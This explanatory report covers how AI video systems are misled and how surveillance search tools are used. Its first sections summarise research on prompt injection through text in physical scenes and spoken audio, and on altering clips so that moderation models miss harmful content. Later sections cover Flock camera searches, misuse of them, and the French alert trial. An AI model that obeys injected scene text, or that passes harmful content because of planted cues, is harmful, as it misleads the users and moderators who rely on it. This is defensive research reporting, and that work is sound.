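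Text placed in a physical scene can also deceive a model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, placed text in real scenes, photographed the scenes with smart glasses in more than 200 places, and tested 12 models. Some of the text was meant to make a model tell a blind user that a dangerous path was safe, or describe a person in the scene negatively. The highest success rates were 96 per cent in simulated tests and 60 per cent in real-world ones. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports over 80 per cent success with a camera on a moving ground vehicle, despite some motion blur and changes in distance and light.

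This is the most realistic way to mislead a fixed camera, since it needs no access to the recording. It could also get other people flagged, for example if a sign beside a door made the model describe every visitor as suspicious. But neither study tested a security camera, which is usually further from what it films than a pair of glasses is.

Speech can have the same effect. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) added to videos a voice that stated a wrong answer, then asked models multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.7 Flash chose that answer 10 per cent of the time without the voice and 43 per cent with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 10 to 32 per cent. Text on the screen had a larger effect, with shares of 57 and 41 per cent respectively.

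On another benchmark, with simple questions about what was visible, the two models followed the false voice or text less than 3 per cent of the time. The benchmarks differ in several ways, including how the voice stated the answer, but one plausible explanation is that the words matter most when the picture alone doesn't answer the question. If so, models would be easier to mislead about blurred or ambiguous security footage.

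Chen and Ghadiyaram took harmful YouTube videos and added a voice saying the video was safe. The share flagged by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model, fell from 26 to 8 per cent. The model also flagged fewer harmless videos with the voice added, so the voice pushed its answers towards "harmless" in general rather than hiding harmful content in particular.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

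In nearly all of these experiments, researchers made the deceptive material themselves. Wang and colleagues also collected 178 harmful videos of the kind they describe from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and the models failed on these in the same way. The makers of these videos may not have been trying to deceive software, since implying an insult also lets them deny it when a person complains.

*Watch, Listen, Understand, Mislead* (2025) states in its introduction, without giving measured rates, that harmful short videos often get past platform rules by using innocent captions, while awareness-raising videos may be flagged for sensitive keywords. In the study's experiments, manipulated short videos fooled most of the then-leading models more than 90 per cent of the time.

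Some web pages already contain instructions aimed at AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) describes some that tried to manipulate reputations or influence hiring software. Putting similar instructions in an uploaded video would take little effort.

There is less evidence about surveillance cameras. *FrameShield* (2025) tested two detectors that use language models to find abnormal events in their footage, and both became much less accurate when the researchers altered the video. A thief on the shop floor can't alter recorded pixels, so this threat comes mainly from someone with access to the camera system. None of these studies documents a real case of someone misleading a shop's or police force's video model.

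They also do not document a real case of somebody using such a trick to get another person flagged. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does study attacks in the laboratory that make safety filters judge harmless material unsafe.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence against a clip hidden between sampled frames is to sample more frames. For a two-minute video, going from 16 frames to one frame a second means processing 120 frames, 7.5 times as many. Spacing the frames randomly takes almost no extra computation and makes decoys harder to place.

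Choosing frames by the question takes less computation. The software scores many candidate frames for how well they match a query such as "violence", and passes only the best to the model. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods in *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*. With these methods, models missed the short harmful clips in about 42, 30 and 17 per cent of videos. In the earlier work, models given evenly spaced frames missed such clips in roughly 90 per cent. Some of that improvement may come from newer models. The software had to score between 60 and 130 frames to choose 32 from a video of about a minute, and the best method used a full video language model to do the scoring.

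The researchers then defeated this defence by making small changes to the harmful clips that lowered their scores. The software stopped selecting the clips, and the miss rate went back up to between 84 and 97 per cent. Re-saving the videos at a lower resolution cut the attack's success by 48 percentage points, but it also removes small details that a moderator might need. An operator can use the method against careless uploaders, but it isn't reliable against skilled ones.

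Cleaning the frames before the model processes them does little to prevent deception. In *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 11 cleaning methods on five open models, using only videos that had already fooled each model. The methods recovered an average of 4.9 per cent of videos when sampling had mostly missed the harmful frames, and 3.0 per cent when harmful content appeared in every frame. This makes sense, because these methods remove noise and a hidden clip isn't noise. The choice of model explained about eight times as much of the variation in results as the choice of cleaning method.

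Zhu and colleagues got a better result by removing token compression and applying the two best cleaning methods, which together raised recovery from 4.8 to 11.0 per cent for content present in every frame. About nine in ten of the videos still deceived the models, and the gains were mostly in the stronger ones. For some models, removing compression also means processing four times as many tokens per frame.

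*Dyslexify* (2025) defends against misleading text by switching off the parts of an image encoder that carry written words. Performance on images with misleading labels improved by up to 22 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one per cent. But the defence weakens the ability to read number plates and name badges, which a camera system often needs. Against speech added to a video, Chen and Ghadiyaram tried further training on misleading examples, which cut the share of answers that followed the voice from 61 to 52 per cent. A reminder to ignore instructions in the video cut it only to 59 per cent.

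Training worked much better against the videos in which harmless parts combine into a harmful message. Wang and colleagues raised detection by more than 60 percentage points in their strongest trained models, without worsening results on harmless videos. But they trained on thousands of examples of the same kind of deception they tested, so a platform would have to know about a trick and collect or generate examples of it before it could do the same.

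Another option is to add a separate detector. Cao and colleagues suggest passing randomly chosen frames to an image model, which typically keeps more detail, but warn that the extra computing may make this impractical. Their encoder result suggests that a small classifier could instead check the encoder's output, which the system has already computed, and raise a warning when the caption doesn't mention what the encoder detected. This would take less computing, but they did not measure how well it would work as a defence.

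Agreement between models is weak evidence when somebody may have tampered with the picture, because the same altered pizza fooled products from three companies. A person is a more independent check, since people recognised nearly all of the videos Wang and colleagues showed them.

People can't watch every video, but they can check a random sample of those the software has passed. Suppose a platform receives 20 million videos a day, one in a thousand is a disguised violation, and the software misses them all. Reviewers who watch 20,000 randomly chosen videos will find about 20 violations. They will miss the other 19,980 or so, but the platform will be able to estimate the total and will have examples to train the software on.

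## Searching camera networks by description and movement

A search can mislead an officer even when nobody has tampered with the video, because the officer sees only the top of a ranked list.

### Fifty clips out of a million

In one day, 116 cameras record about a million ten-second clips. Suppose a detective is looking for a man who snatched a bag, and 20 of those clips show him. The detective types "a man in an orange vest pushing a bicycle". The software compares the description's embedding with each clip's embedding and shows the 50 closest matches, 12 of which show the man.

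precision = 12 / 50 = 24 per cent

recall = 12 / 20 = 60 per cent

Most of the clips on the screen are wrong, but the search still makes the man much easier to find. Nearly one in four of the 50 clips shows him, compared with 1 in 50,000 of all the day's clips. Watching the 50 takes about eight minutes, while watching the whole day's footage would take 2,778 hours.

The detective doesn't see the other 8 relevant clips, one of which might show the man taking off the vest. The detective could ask for a longer list, but if the last of the 8 ranks 4,000th, reaching it means watching eleven hours of video, and nothing on the screen would show when to stop. Setting a minimum score has the same problem, because a high minimum hides real matches and a low one fills the screen with wrong ones.

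### When the person is not in the archive

If the thief never passed a camera, the software still ranks some clip first, and that clip tends to look more convincing the larger the archive is. As an invented example, suppose the scores of irrelevant clips follow a bell curve with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The best of 1,000 such clips will typically score about 0.28, and the best of a million about 0.34. A clip that really shows the thief might score 0.30, which would put it first in the small archive but behind an irrelevant clip in the large one.

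Descriptions also fit many people, so a nationwide search that works well for a number plate, which belongs to one car, can work badly for a description. If one person in 2,000 wears a grey hoodie and carries a black backpack, about 50 of every 100,000 people who pass the cameras will fit that description. Among ten million people, about 5,000 would fit it.

An empty result does not show that nothing happened. The man may have passed where there is no camera, or the system may have deleted the footage, or his orange vest may have looked brown under a street lamp. Suppose the detective thinks there is an even chance that he passed, and that the search finds 60 per cent of relevant clips. If he would appear in only one clip, the chance that he passed is still 29 per cent after an empty search:

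(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

If he appeared in three clips and the software's errors were independent, the chance of missing him in all of them would fall to 6 per cent. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same vest in the same bad light can cause the same error three times. Missed matches can also harm a suspect who says they were at the bus station at nine, because they could lose their alibi if the search fails to find them there.

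### Words that embeddings handle badly

Many text search systems are based on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that converts pictures and sentences into directly comparable embeddings. Researchers have found several kinds of query that such models handle badly.

Searches by description can fail when the query includes a negation. Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models on images and videos with descriptions that mentioned what was absent. The models often did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions because they treated "with" and "without" as nearly the same. An officer who searches for "a cyclist without a helmet" may get cyclists with helmets. Extra training on negated captions raised recall on negated queries by 10 per cent.

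Searches that combine attributes can also fail. A search for "a red jacket and a blue bag" can return a blue jacket and a red bag. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) traced this error to the comparison between the sentence's embedding and the picture's. Both embeddings record which colour goes with which object, but the comparison largely loses that information. A simple adjustment to the sentence's embedding recovered much of it, so this weakness is partly fixable.

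Search results can also differ by demographic group. In *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model*, Hausladen and colleagues (2025) made artificial faces that varied one trait at a time, such as age, gender, race or expression, and measured how closely CLIP matched each face with words about character. Age, gender and race all changed the scores, and Black women's faces received extreme scores. The study used still pictures and an older model, so the size of the effect in current camera searches is unknown. But a search for somebody who looks "suspicious" would probably rank people partly by their age, gender and race.

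Having a video language model check each result should help with negation and colours, but it can't recover footage that the first search missed. In the bag thief example, a perfect check would raise precision from 24 to 100 per cent but leave recall at 60 per cent.

### Flock and searches for people

Police use of such searches is best documented for Flock Safety, because reporters and residents have used public records laws to get the search logs. The network has more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to Biddle's *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People for the Crime of Standing Around* (2026). Its cameras are best known for reading number plates, but a feature called FreeForm lets officers search by typing a description instead. An officer quoted on the company's page *Flock FreeForm* used to go through 6,000 hits to find a car and now gets three, which saves time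 if the right car is among them.

FreeForm can also find people, but this requires a full video camera rather than a plate reader. Police departments have used it at least hundreds of times to look for particular people, according to 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. The queries included "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and "person on skateboard", and some mentioned the person's race or signs of their political views. Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

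Two of the three queries that 404 Media quotes, "person on skateboard" and "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", appear in the logs of Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta. In *The Platform*, Van Pelt attributes both, along with searches for a unicycle and a "rocket car", to a Flock vice-president with a search account on the Dunwoody police network. Van Pelt writes for Have I Been Flocked?, a site that collects Flock logs and is openly hostile to the company. If the attribution is right, some of the searches for people were made by sales staff trying out the product, not by police, but nobody can say how many without the names behind the other searches.

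Flock Safety staff searched camera footage in Dunwoody even though the company's FAQ had promised that nobody from Flock was accessing customers' footage. Sales employees also opened cameras in a children's gymnastics room, a playground and a school to demonstrate the system to other police departments, 404 Media reported in *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. Dunwoody still renewed its contract. Flock describes some of the Dunwoody searches as authorised tests of its content filter and says such tools need real-world examples to work properly, but this is hardly reassuring because the staff were searching live footage of real people.

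WIRED reconstructed part of Flock's interface from code the company sends to officers' browsers and found a watch list that works on people, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. An officer marks out part of a city and types a description such as "person wearing scrubs", and the system keeps searching the camera footage until someone matches. Near a hospital, that description could match hundreds of people a day. The interface displays a warning that AI can make mistakes but gives officers no way to judge how often. Officers can rate the results, and Flock uses the ratings to refine later ones. This can improve precision, but officers can't rate relevant clips that the search missed.

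### Searching for a pattern of movement

In August 2026, WIRED described a Flock tool called OS Investigate, which investigators can use before they have a suspect. Its reporters and an independent researcher built a mock-up of the interface from files exposed through Flock's login pages. They could see the prompts and the search forms, but not the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. Flock was testing the tool with a small group of agencies and told WIRED that its functions might change before release.

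Flock's AI tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts that officers can edit, according to *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* (Gizmodo). *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 19 of the prompts WIRED examined look for patterns, and that 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. The officer instead supplies a place, a period and a behaviour. One prompt lists the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood over 14 days, to find possible witnesses. Another lists vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. The tool can then link a plate to names, addresses, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

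The shop prompt could help find an organised gang of shoplifters, but most of the drivers it finds will be ordinary shoppers. Suppose 50,000 private cars pass a town's cameras in three days, 10 belong to the gang, and all 10 fit the pattern. If 2 per cent of the other drivers also fit, the list will have about 1,010 drivers, and about 1 in 100 of them will be a thief. Running "workups" of relatives and phone numbers on everyone listed would mean investigating about 1,000 people who were only running errands. The tool leaves out buses, large lorries and business vans, which removes some obvious false matches and concentrates the search on private drivers.

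Flock says that OS Investigate is separate from its plate readers and helps investigators use information their agencies already hold. That is accurate but incomplete, because joining the records creates new information. Neither a plate sighting nor an old arrest record alone shows where someone with two arrests parks at night.

Police could already do some of this with Flock's older products. The ACLU describes a "convoy search" that finds vehicles often seen together and another that finds vehicles seen in several places. It argues that such searches "generate suspicion" where police used to need suspicion first. That description fits an April 2025 case in which Wisconsin deputies stopped a man after using the cameras to track his car to Michigan and back. The charging document, quoted by 404 Media, notes that his car "travels to Michigan frequently" and that marijuana is legal there. Many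 people who live near the border also drive to Michigan often.

### What the 1,200 loitering searches were

In September 2026 several outlets reported that police had used Flock against people who were just hanging around. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) states in its subheading that police used 1,200 cameras, but the page's description mentions 1,200 camera logs. The figure comes from Biddle's article in The Intercept, where it is the number of searches.

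Biddle obtained records from the police department in Plano, a small town in Illinois. Agencies across the country had searched Plano's cameras more than 1,200 times under the label "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". Most of them probably had no interest in Plano, since one search can cover thousands of camera networks. Police in Norcross, Georgia, more than 600 miles away, ran a search that covered 6,098 networks, including Plano's.

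Biddle calls the Plano figure a tiny fraction of the national total. That may be right, but the logs are not enough to tell, because a nationwide search appears in the log of every town that shares its cameras. Plano's log would therefore contain most of the widest searches but miss other towns' purely local ones. Adding up the logs of a hundred towns would count the same search up to a hundred times. The same caution applies to Dunwoody, whose data was part of more than 17 million searches, according to records that a resident gave WSB-TV. Houston police ran 961,395 of these, and surely most were not aimed at Dunwoody.

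The label is also imprecise. Since December 2025, Flock has required officers to pick an offence from a menu based on the FBI's crime statistics categories, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. Curfew, loitering and vagrancy share one entry. Many of the 1,200 searches were ordinary searches for a number plate, and Biddle could not tell how many concerned people on foot.

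Some officers' notes are clearer. Police in LaGrange, Georgia, searched because someone was "lingering at a stop sign around midnight". Police in Tennessee searched more than 17,000 cameras and gave the reason as a suspicious person at a planned protest site. Most of the loitering searches had no case number, so the number of these searches is a poor measure of how often this happens. But the records are good evidence that officers can search thousands of cameras for something that is barely an offence, and that nothing in the system stops them.

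### What the logs revealed about officers

The logs show that some officers searched for wives, girlfriends and acquaintances. The Washington Post found about 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing Flock, many of them for tracking current or former partners. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 200 incidents involving plate readers, but these include wrongful stops and use by people outside the police. In one entry, a sheriff's office in South Carolina fired a lieutenant over 62 alleged unauthorised searches for his spouse and other people he knew.

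Other searches were made openly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed logs from June 2024 to October 2025 and found hundreds of plate searches that used terms for Romani people, some of them slurs, and many that listed no suspected crime. The searches went through thousands of departments' systems, and as far as the EFF could tell, none of those departments objected.

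Search logs can contain the wrong name or a vague reason for the search. 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras* reports that a Drug Enforcement Administration agent used a local Illinois officer's password, without the officer's knowledge, to search for an immigration suspect, so the log would have named the wrong person. Van Pelt also cites a bulletin that law enforcement agencies circulated in December 2025, advising officers to keep the stated reason as vague as permissible, for example "Investigation".

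In the same month, according to van Pelt, Flock told its customers that it would remove officers' names, the plates they searched and their written reasons from audit logs. The company said this protected officers and active investigations. That is a reasonable concern, since a published log could tell a suspect that police are looking for his car. But without a name and a plate, an outsider can no longer see that one officer has searched for the same woman 60 times. The records Biddle obtained still include some officers' notes from 2026, so the removal was apparently incomplete.

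### What police find with the cameras

Police credit Flock with solving a lot of crime. From January 2025 to mid-July 2026, Flock helped Raleigh, North Carolina, recover 154 stolen vehicles and almost $1.8 million in stolen property, clear 244 criminal cases and find seven missing people, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Flock supplied some of the answers on that page. The city pays about $75,000 a year for the system.

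Flock's chief executive says in Langley (2026), *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, that the company helps solve more than a million crimes a year nationally, and that it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026 alone. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report its use in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. They also report that it helped police find and arrest a former officer whom authorities accused of threatening to attack a Louisiana festival, though a grand jury later decided not to charge him.

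These figures cover cases in which the cameras played some part. They don't show how many of those cases would have gone unsolved without the cameras, which would require comparing similar towns with and without them, or the same town before and after. Some benefit is very likely, because a list of stolen plates and a camera on a main road is a cheap way to find a stolen car, but that is also the simplest thing the network does. The published totals don't separate searches by plate from searches by description or by pattern, so a good record on stolen cars is weak evidence on whether police should be able to search for a person on a skateboard.

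### Flock's changes of August 2026

Flock lost business because of public anger. Rankin and Lauer cite a tracker, run by opponents of the technology, that lists more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts or turned off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026. On 13 August Flock announced a set of changes.

The default storage period fell from 30 days to 7. Langley wrote that police run over 90 per cent of searches without a full plate within a week, so the loss to investigators should be small. Detectives can save particular records for longer as evidence. But existing customers keep their current periods, so the new default mainly affects towns that sign up later or choose to change.

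By the end of 2026, police must also give a case code for every search, except in emergencies, when administrators review the search afterwards. Cities can choose the offences for which other agencies may search their cameras. They could, for instance, allow searches for stolen cars and block those for immigration enforcement. Every police customer must also turn on Audit Assistance, which flags abnormal searches and which over a third of customers had already turned on voluntarily. The system will now lock out a flagged officer until an administrator has reviewed the case.

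Some evidence suggests that Audit Assistance works. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August 2026, four of them officers, after learning of misuse through the tool's voluntary version. The tool looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers can't dodge them. Marlow, a lawyer at the ACLU, notes that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool could be catching 95 per cent of them or 5 per cent. Independent testers could check the tool fairly simply by running a few hundred fake stalking searches and counting the alerts. It seems well suited to catching an officer who keeps tracking his wife, but less suited to catching one who searches once for everyone near a protest, because that search would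 look like ordinary work.

The ACLU (2026) called the shorter storage period a step in the right direction but said most of the other changes repeated measures that had already failed. Lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026), which is suing Norfolk, Virginia, over its cameras, said too few people audit searches there to do it properly. The rules on case codes and audits cover only police, but Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* notes that businesses are customers too.

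### What the filters block

One of Flock Safety's word-based filters checks the stated reason for a search. If an officer gives a reason connected with immigration enforcement or reproductive care, the search skips every network whose administrator has turned the filter on. According to Flock Safety, the platform does not store or log the prohibited query. An officer who gets no results can therefore enter "investigation" as the reason and search again, and auditors will not find the first attempt.

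The filter on FreeForm descriptions leaves a record. *Who Is Flock Intelligence?*, from Have I Been Flocked?, examined 606 searches of Dunwoody's cameras made between August and December 2025 by an account linked to Flock, not to any police force. The table shows how the filter treated some of these searches.

| Query | What the filter did |
|---|---|
| "vehicle with trump bumper sticker" | Warned, then ran the search |
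| "a car with a british flag" | Warned, then ran the search |
| "vehicle with a Dallas Cowboys star sticker" | Ran the search |
| "yellow backpack" (on a person) | Ran the search |
| "car with two occupants" | Blocked |
| "crazy looking car" | Blocked |

Blocking a search for "crazy looking car" makes sense because models can judge such words differently depending on race or gender. Allowing a search for a candidate's bumper sticker after a warning is harder to defend, because the results for one town would list that candidate's supporters, and a warning stops only officers who already feel uneasy. According to TechRadar, the filter also blocks terms for race, ethnicity and religion, and Flock says that a search for "Star of David" returned nothing in its test. However, 404 Media found logged searches that mention race. Officers may have run them before the block existed, or the filter may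 have missed them.

A word filter also cannot stop a search that avoids the blocked words. Someone looking for worshippers can describe their clothes, and someone looking for protesters can describe their signs. The movement prompts in OS Investigate work without a description and need only a place and a time, such as a mosque on a Friday.

### The same tools in China

Chinese police have combined cameras with other records on a larger scale and with fewer checks. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that drew on cameras, checkpoints and personal records. Officials received instructions through the app to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or often avoiding the front door. Some of the people flagged were sent to detention camps.

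The design resembles a pattern search in that it starts from behaviour and produces names, but people's ability to challenge the searches differs. A Dunwoody resident requested the logs, read them out to the city and got on television. Nobody in Xinjiang could do that, and no court was likely to stop the police. Similar camera technology is available outside China, where Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, sells recorders with plain-language search.

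### Do police need a warrant?

American law limits this kind of surveillance mainly through the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Courts define a search as an intrusion on privacy that a person could reasonably expect. Police usually need a warrant for one, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. If typing a query into Flock isn't a search in this sense, the Constitution doesn't require police to have a reason for it.

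In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to follow a car. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements, since anyone could have watched him. The Court left open how it would rule on "dragnet" surveillance.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police need a warrant to get seven days or more of a person's phone location records. The FBI had obtained 127 days of records on a robbery suspect, with 12,898 location points, or about 101 a day. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the records gave police a cheap and detailed history of everywhere a person had been, which they could consult after the fact for almost anybody. He added that the ruling did not call ordinary security cameras into question.

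Flock's new default storage period is seven days, the same length of time at issue in *Carpenter*. The Supreme Court did not decide whether police need a warrant for fewer days, or whether roadside camera images count as the same kind of record as the cellphone location data in that case. Lower courts have had to address both questions.

The federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states went furthest, in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). Baltimore had hired planes that photographed about 90 per cent of the city every second for about 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots in the pictures, which police kept for 45 days. The judges held, by eight votes to seven, that using the pictures to trace someone's movements was a search, because police could work out who a dot was by following it to a house and checking footage from cameras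 on the ground. The dissenters objected that the planes couldn't follow anyone through the night, and that a city with so many murders should be free to try using them.

Courts have mostly sided with the police on plate readers. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), the highest court in Massachusetts found that four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod recorded too little to count as a search, though it said that enough cameras in enough places would. The Institute for Justice's suit against Norfolk tests whether the city's network of more than 170 Flock cameras is large enough. A federal judge let the case go ahead in February 2025. Records from the case showed that the cameras had logged one plaintiff's car 526 times in about four and a half months, or roughly four times a day, compared with 101 phone location points a day in *Carpenter*. In January 2026 the judge ruled for the city, finding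 that the cameras did not capture enough to reveal the whole of a person's movements.

Both sides accept that any one sighting is public, but they disagree about whether combining many creates something private. Opponents of the cameras argue that a neighbour may see you outside a clinic, but no neighbour sees you at the clinic, the lawyer's office and the motel in the same month. Even four sightings a day can be revealing. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Police can already identify a car by its plate, but the result shows how distinctive even a few ordinary trips are.

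Supporters answer that if police may search one camera without a warrant but not a thousand, an officer can't know in advance whether a given query needs one. They add that police have always been allowed to follow a suspect through the streets, and that a town that votes for cameras has made its own choice. Warrants also take time, which matters when a child is missing, although the law already lets police act without one in an emergency.

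Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Rankin and Lauer that judges should decide who gets searched for and when. Chuck Wexler, who runs a research group for police leaders, thinks a balance is more likely to come from department policy than from changes by the company. The logs support Frommer's view for long histories of one person's movements, because the officers who stalked their partners worked in departments that already had policies. But requiring a warrant for a quick check on a stolen plate would add delay and protect almost nobody.

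Searches by description and pattern fit this debate badly. *Carpenter* protects a known person from police who want a long record of where he has been. A query for everybody who visited three shops in three days collects only a few sightings of each of a thousand strangers, so a judge who counts days or sightings per person might find that no Fourth Amendment search occurred. A warrant would also be hard to write, because police have to say whom or what they expect to find, and the officer is running the query to learn that.

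## Live alerts and false alarms

A live alert arrives without an officer having typed a query, as they would for a search. It is often about a person nobody was looking for, and the operator may have only seconds to decide how to respond.

### From a score to a patrol

The software scores each moment of a live feed for the event it is set to find, for example 0.83 for "person on the tracks". If the score passes a threshold chosen by the supplier or customer, an alert appears on an operator's screen. The operator checks the feed and, if the event seems real, sends somebody, who may not arrive in time.

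As with the minimum score in a search, a low threshold brings more false alarms and a high one misses more real events. Neither changes the base rate, which causes most of the trouble. Suppose a city has software check 1,000 cameras once a minute:

checks per day = 1,000 × 60 × 24 = 1,440,000

Suppose also that two real events happen that day, and that the software detects 90 per cent of such events and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of ordinary checks.

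false alarms = 1,440,000 × 0.0001 = 144

true alerts = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

About 1 alert in 80 is real, even though the software wrongly flags only one ordinary check in 10,000. If it caught every real event, the share would rise only to about 1 in 73. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag no more than one ordinary check in 800,000.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the software also misses more real events. If false alarms fall to 14 a day and detection falls from 90 to 60 per cent, still only about 1 alert in 13 is real.

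Whether 1 in 80 is acceptable depends on what follows the alert. An operator who spends a minute on each alert can review a day's alerts in about two and a half hours, instead of watching 24,000 hours of footage, so the false alarms are acceptable. If a patrol goes out to every alert, officers will confront innocent people or find nobody 144 times a day.

In practice, errors also cluster. If the software mistakes a bench for a suitcase once, it will probably do so again at the next check, so one badly placed camera, checked every minute, could produce 1,440 false alarms a day.

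### The French trial

The fullest public record of live alerts comes from the trial under France's 2023 Olympics law, which allowed the software only to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The law required an evaluation, published as the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025). Members of parliament and independent experts made up half of the committee, and the rest represented the services involved, including the police and transport companies that had used the software.

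Four operators took part: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP, and the town of Cannes. The first three used software from Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. The trial covered up to about 30 events, 70 places and 800 cameras, and cost just under €0.9 million.

This was the older kind of video analytics, with fixed detectors that did not learn from the cameras they ran on. Staff drew a detection zone on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. The alert gave the camera, the time and the type of event, but did not mark what in the picture had set it off, so the operator had to work that out. RATP would have liked such a marker, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyse the picture without one.

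At RATP, staff in a separate room looked at each alert first and compared it with footage from neighbouring cameras. If they still thought it might be real, they called the security control room, which decided whether to send a team.

The table gives the committee's judgement on each of the eight permitted events, with examples of what went wrong.

| Event | Performance | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
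| Entry into a prohibited area | Satisfactory | Shadows, reflections, branches in the wind, passengers leaving trains |
| Movement against the flow | Satisfactory | A single step the wrong way could raise an alert |
| Excessive crowd density | Satisfactory | Miscounts when people stood close together |
| Crowd movements | Uncertain | People calmly walking in the same direction |
| Abandoned objects | Uneven | Benches, bins, puddles, people sitting still |
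| Weapons | Uneven | Bag straps, pushchairs, outstretched arms |
| Start of a fire | Very poor | Headlights, emergency lights, lit signs, fountains at sunset |
| Person on the ground after a fall | Very poor | Objects of similar size, and once the pavement itself |

Homeless people were among those the software mistook for abandoned objects, and the committee considered this worse than its mistakes about furniture. A suspected abandoned bag can bring a security cordon and a dog team, so a man asleep in a station could attract guards by not moving. The committee saw no sign that anyone had used the software to target homeless people, but warned that someone could do so by diverting it from its legal purpose.

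Cameras mounted low, in well-lit corridors, gave the best results. Performance fell at night and in bad weather. Some operators had tuned their cameras in sunshine and had to switch a few off when heavy rain came at the start of the Games.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The operators counted their false alarms, though each had its own method.

| Operator and period | Event | Alerts | False |
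|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Entry into a prohibited area | 1,546 | 21% |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned objects | 193 | 78% |
| RATP, Olympics | Excessive density | 346 | 12% |
| SNCF, 56 days of use | Entry into a prohibited area | 893 | 26% |
| SNCF, 56 days of use | Abandoned objects | 629 | 67% |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Excessive density | 401 | 10% |

Most of these shares are far better than the 1 in 80 in the worked example, mainly because the events were common. People enter prohibited areas all day, and many of them are maintenance workers who are supposed to be there. The software correctly detected these workers, but the operator had no use for the alerts.

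During the Olympics, RATP's system produced 2,085 alerts, of which 1,569 were technically correct. Staff considered 14 worth acting on, about 1 in 150 of all alerts. A supplier could truthfully advertise 75 per cent precision for this system, even though almost none of its alerts mattered to staff. SNCF had 270 alerts for abandoned objects during the Games. In 168 cases there was no such object, in 81 the object was a bucket or other cleaning equipment, and 21 alerts were relevant.

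Cannes had the worst experience. During the film festival in May 2024, 17 cameras produced 37,194 alerts in 13 days, about one every 30 seconds, and the town had one officer per shift to handle them. Officers processed 25,639 alerts, none of which required anyone to go and look. More than 11,000 went unprocessed and could have included a real emergency.

By the Christmas market, the town had chosen better-placed cameras and raised the thresholds. False alerts fell, and officers who had been discouraged in May said they were satisfied. The committee attributed the improvement to better setup and cooperation with the supplier.

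Higher thresholds can also make a detector look better than it is. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the detector raised no alerts during the Olympics, though it had raised one before the Games, at a Taylor Swift concert. Cannes got no density alerts during the festival for the same reason. A detector that almost never goes off produces hardly any false alarms, but the operator can't tell whether it would work in a crowd crush.

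### The misses nobody counted

The trial produced almost no evidence on missed events. To count them, people have to watch the same feeds as the software and note what it fails to report, and the operators said they lacked the time and staff. The committee asked several times for at least a sample, but only some operators provided one, and only occasionally. The trial therefore provides no basis for the 90 per cent in the worked example, or for any other recall figure.

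SNCF searched its incident records for events that the software should have caught but missed, and found none. This is weak evidence that the software missed nothing, because the records contain only events that somebody noticed. SNCF also looked into severe crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024 and found that none of the cameras set up to measure density had a view of it.

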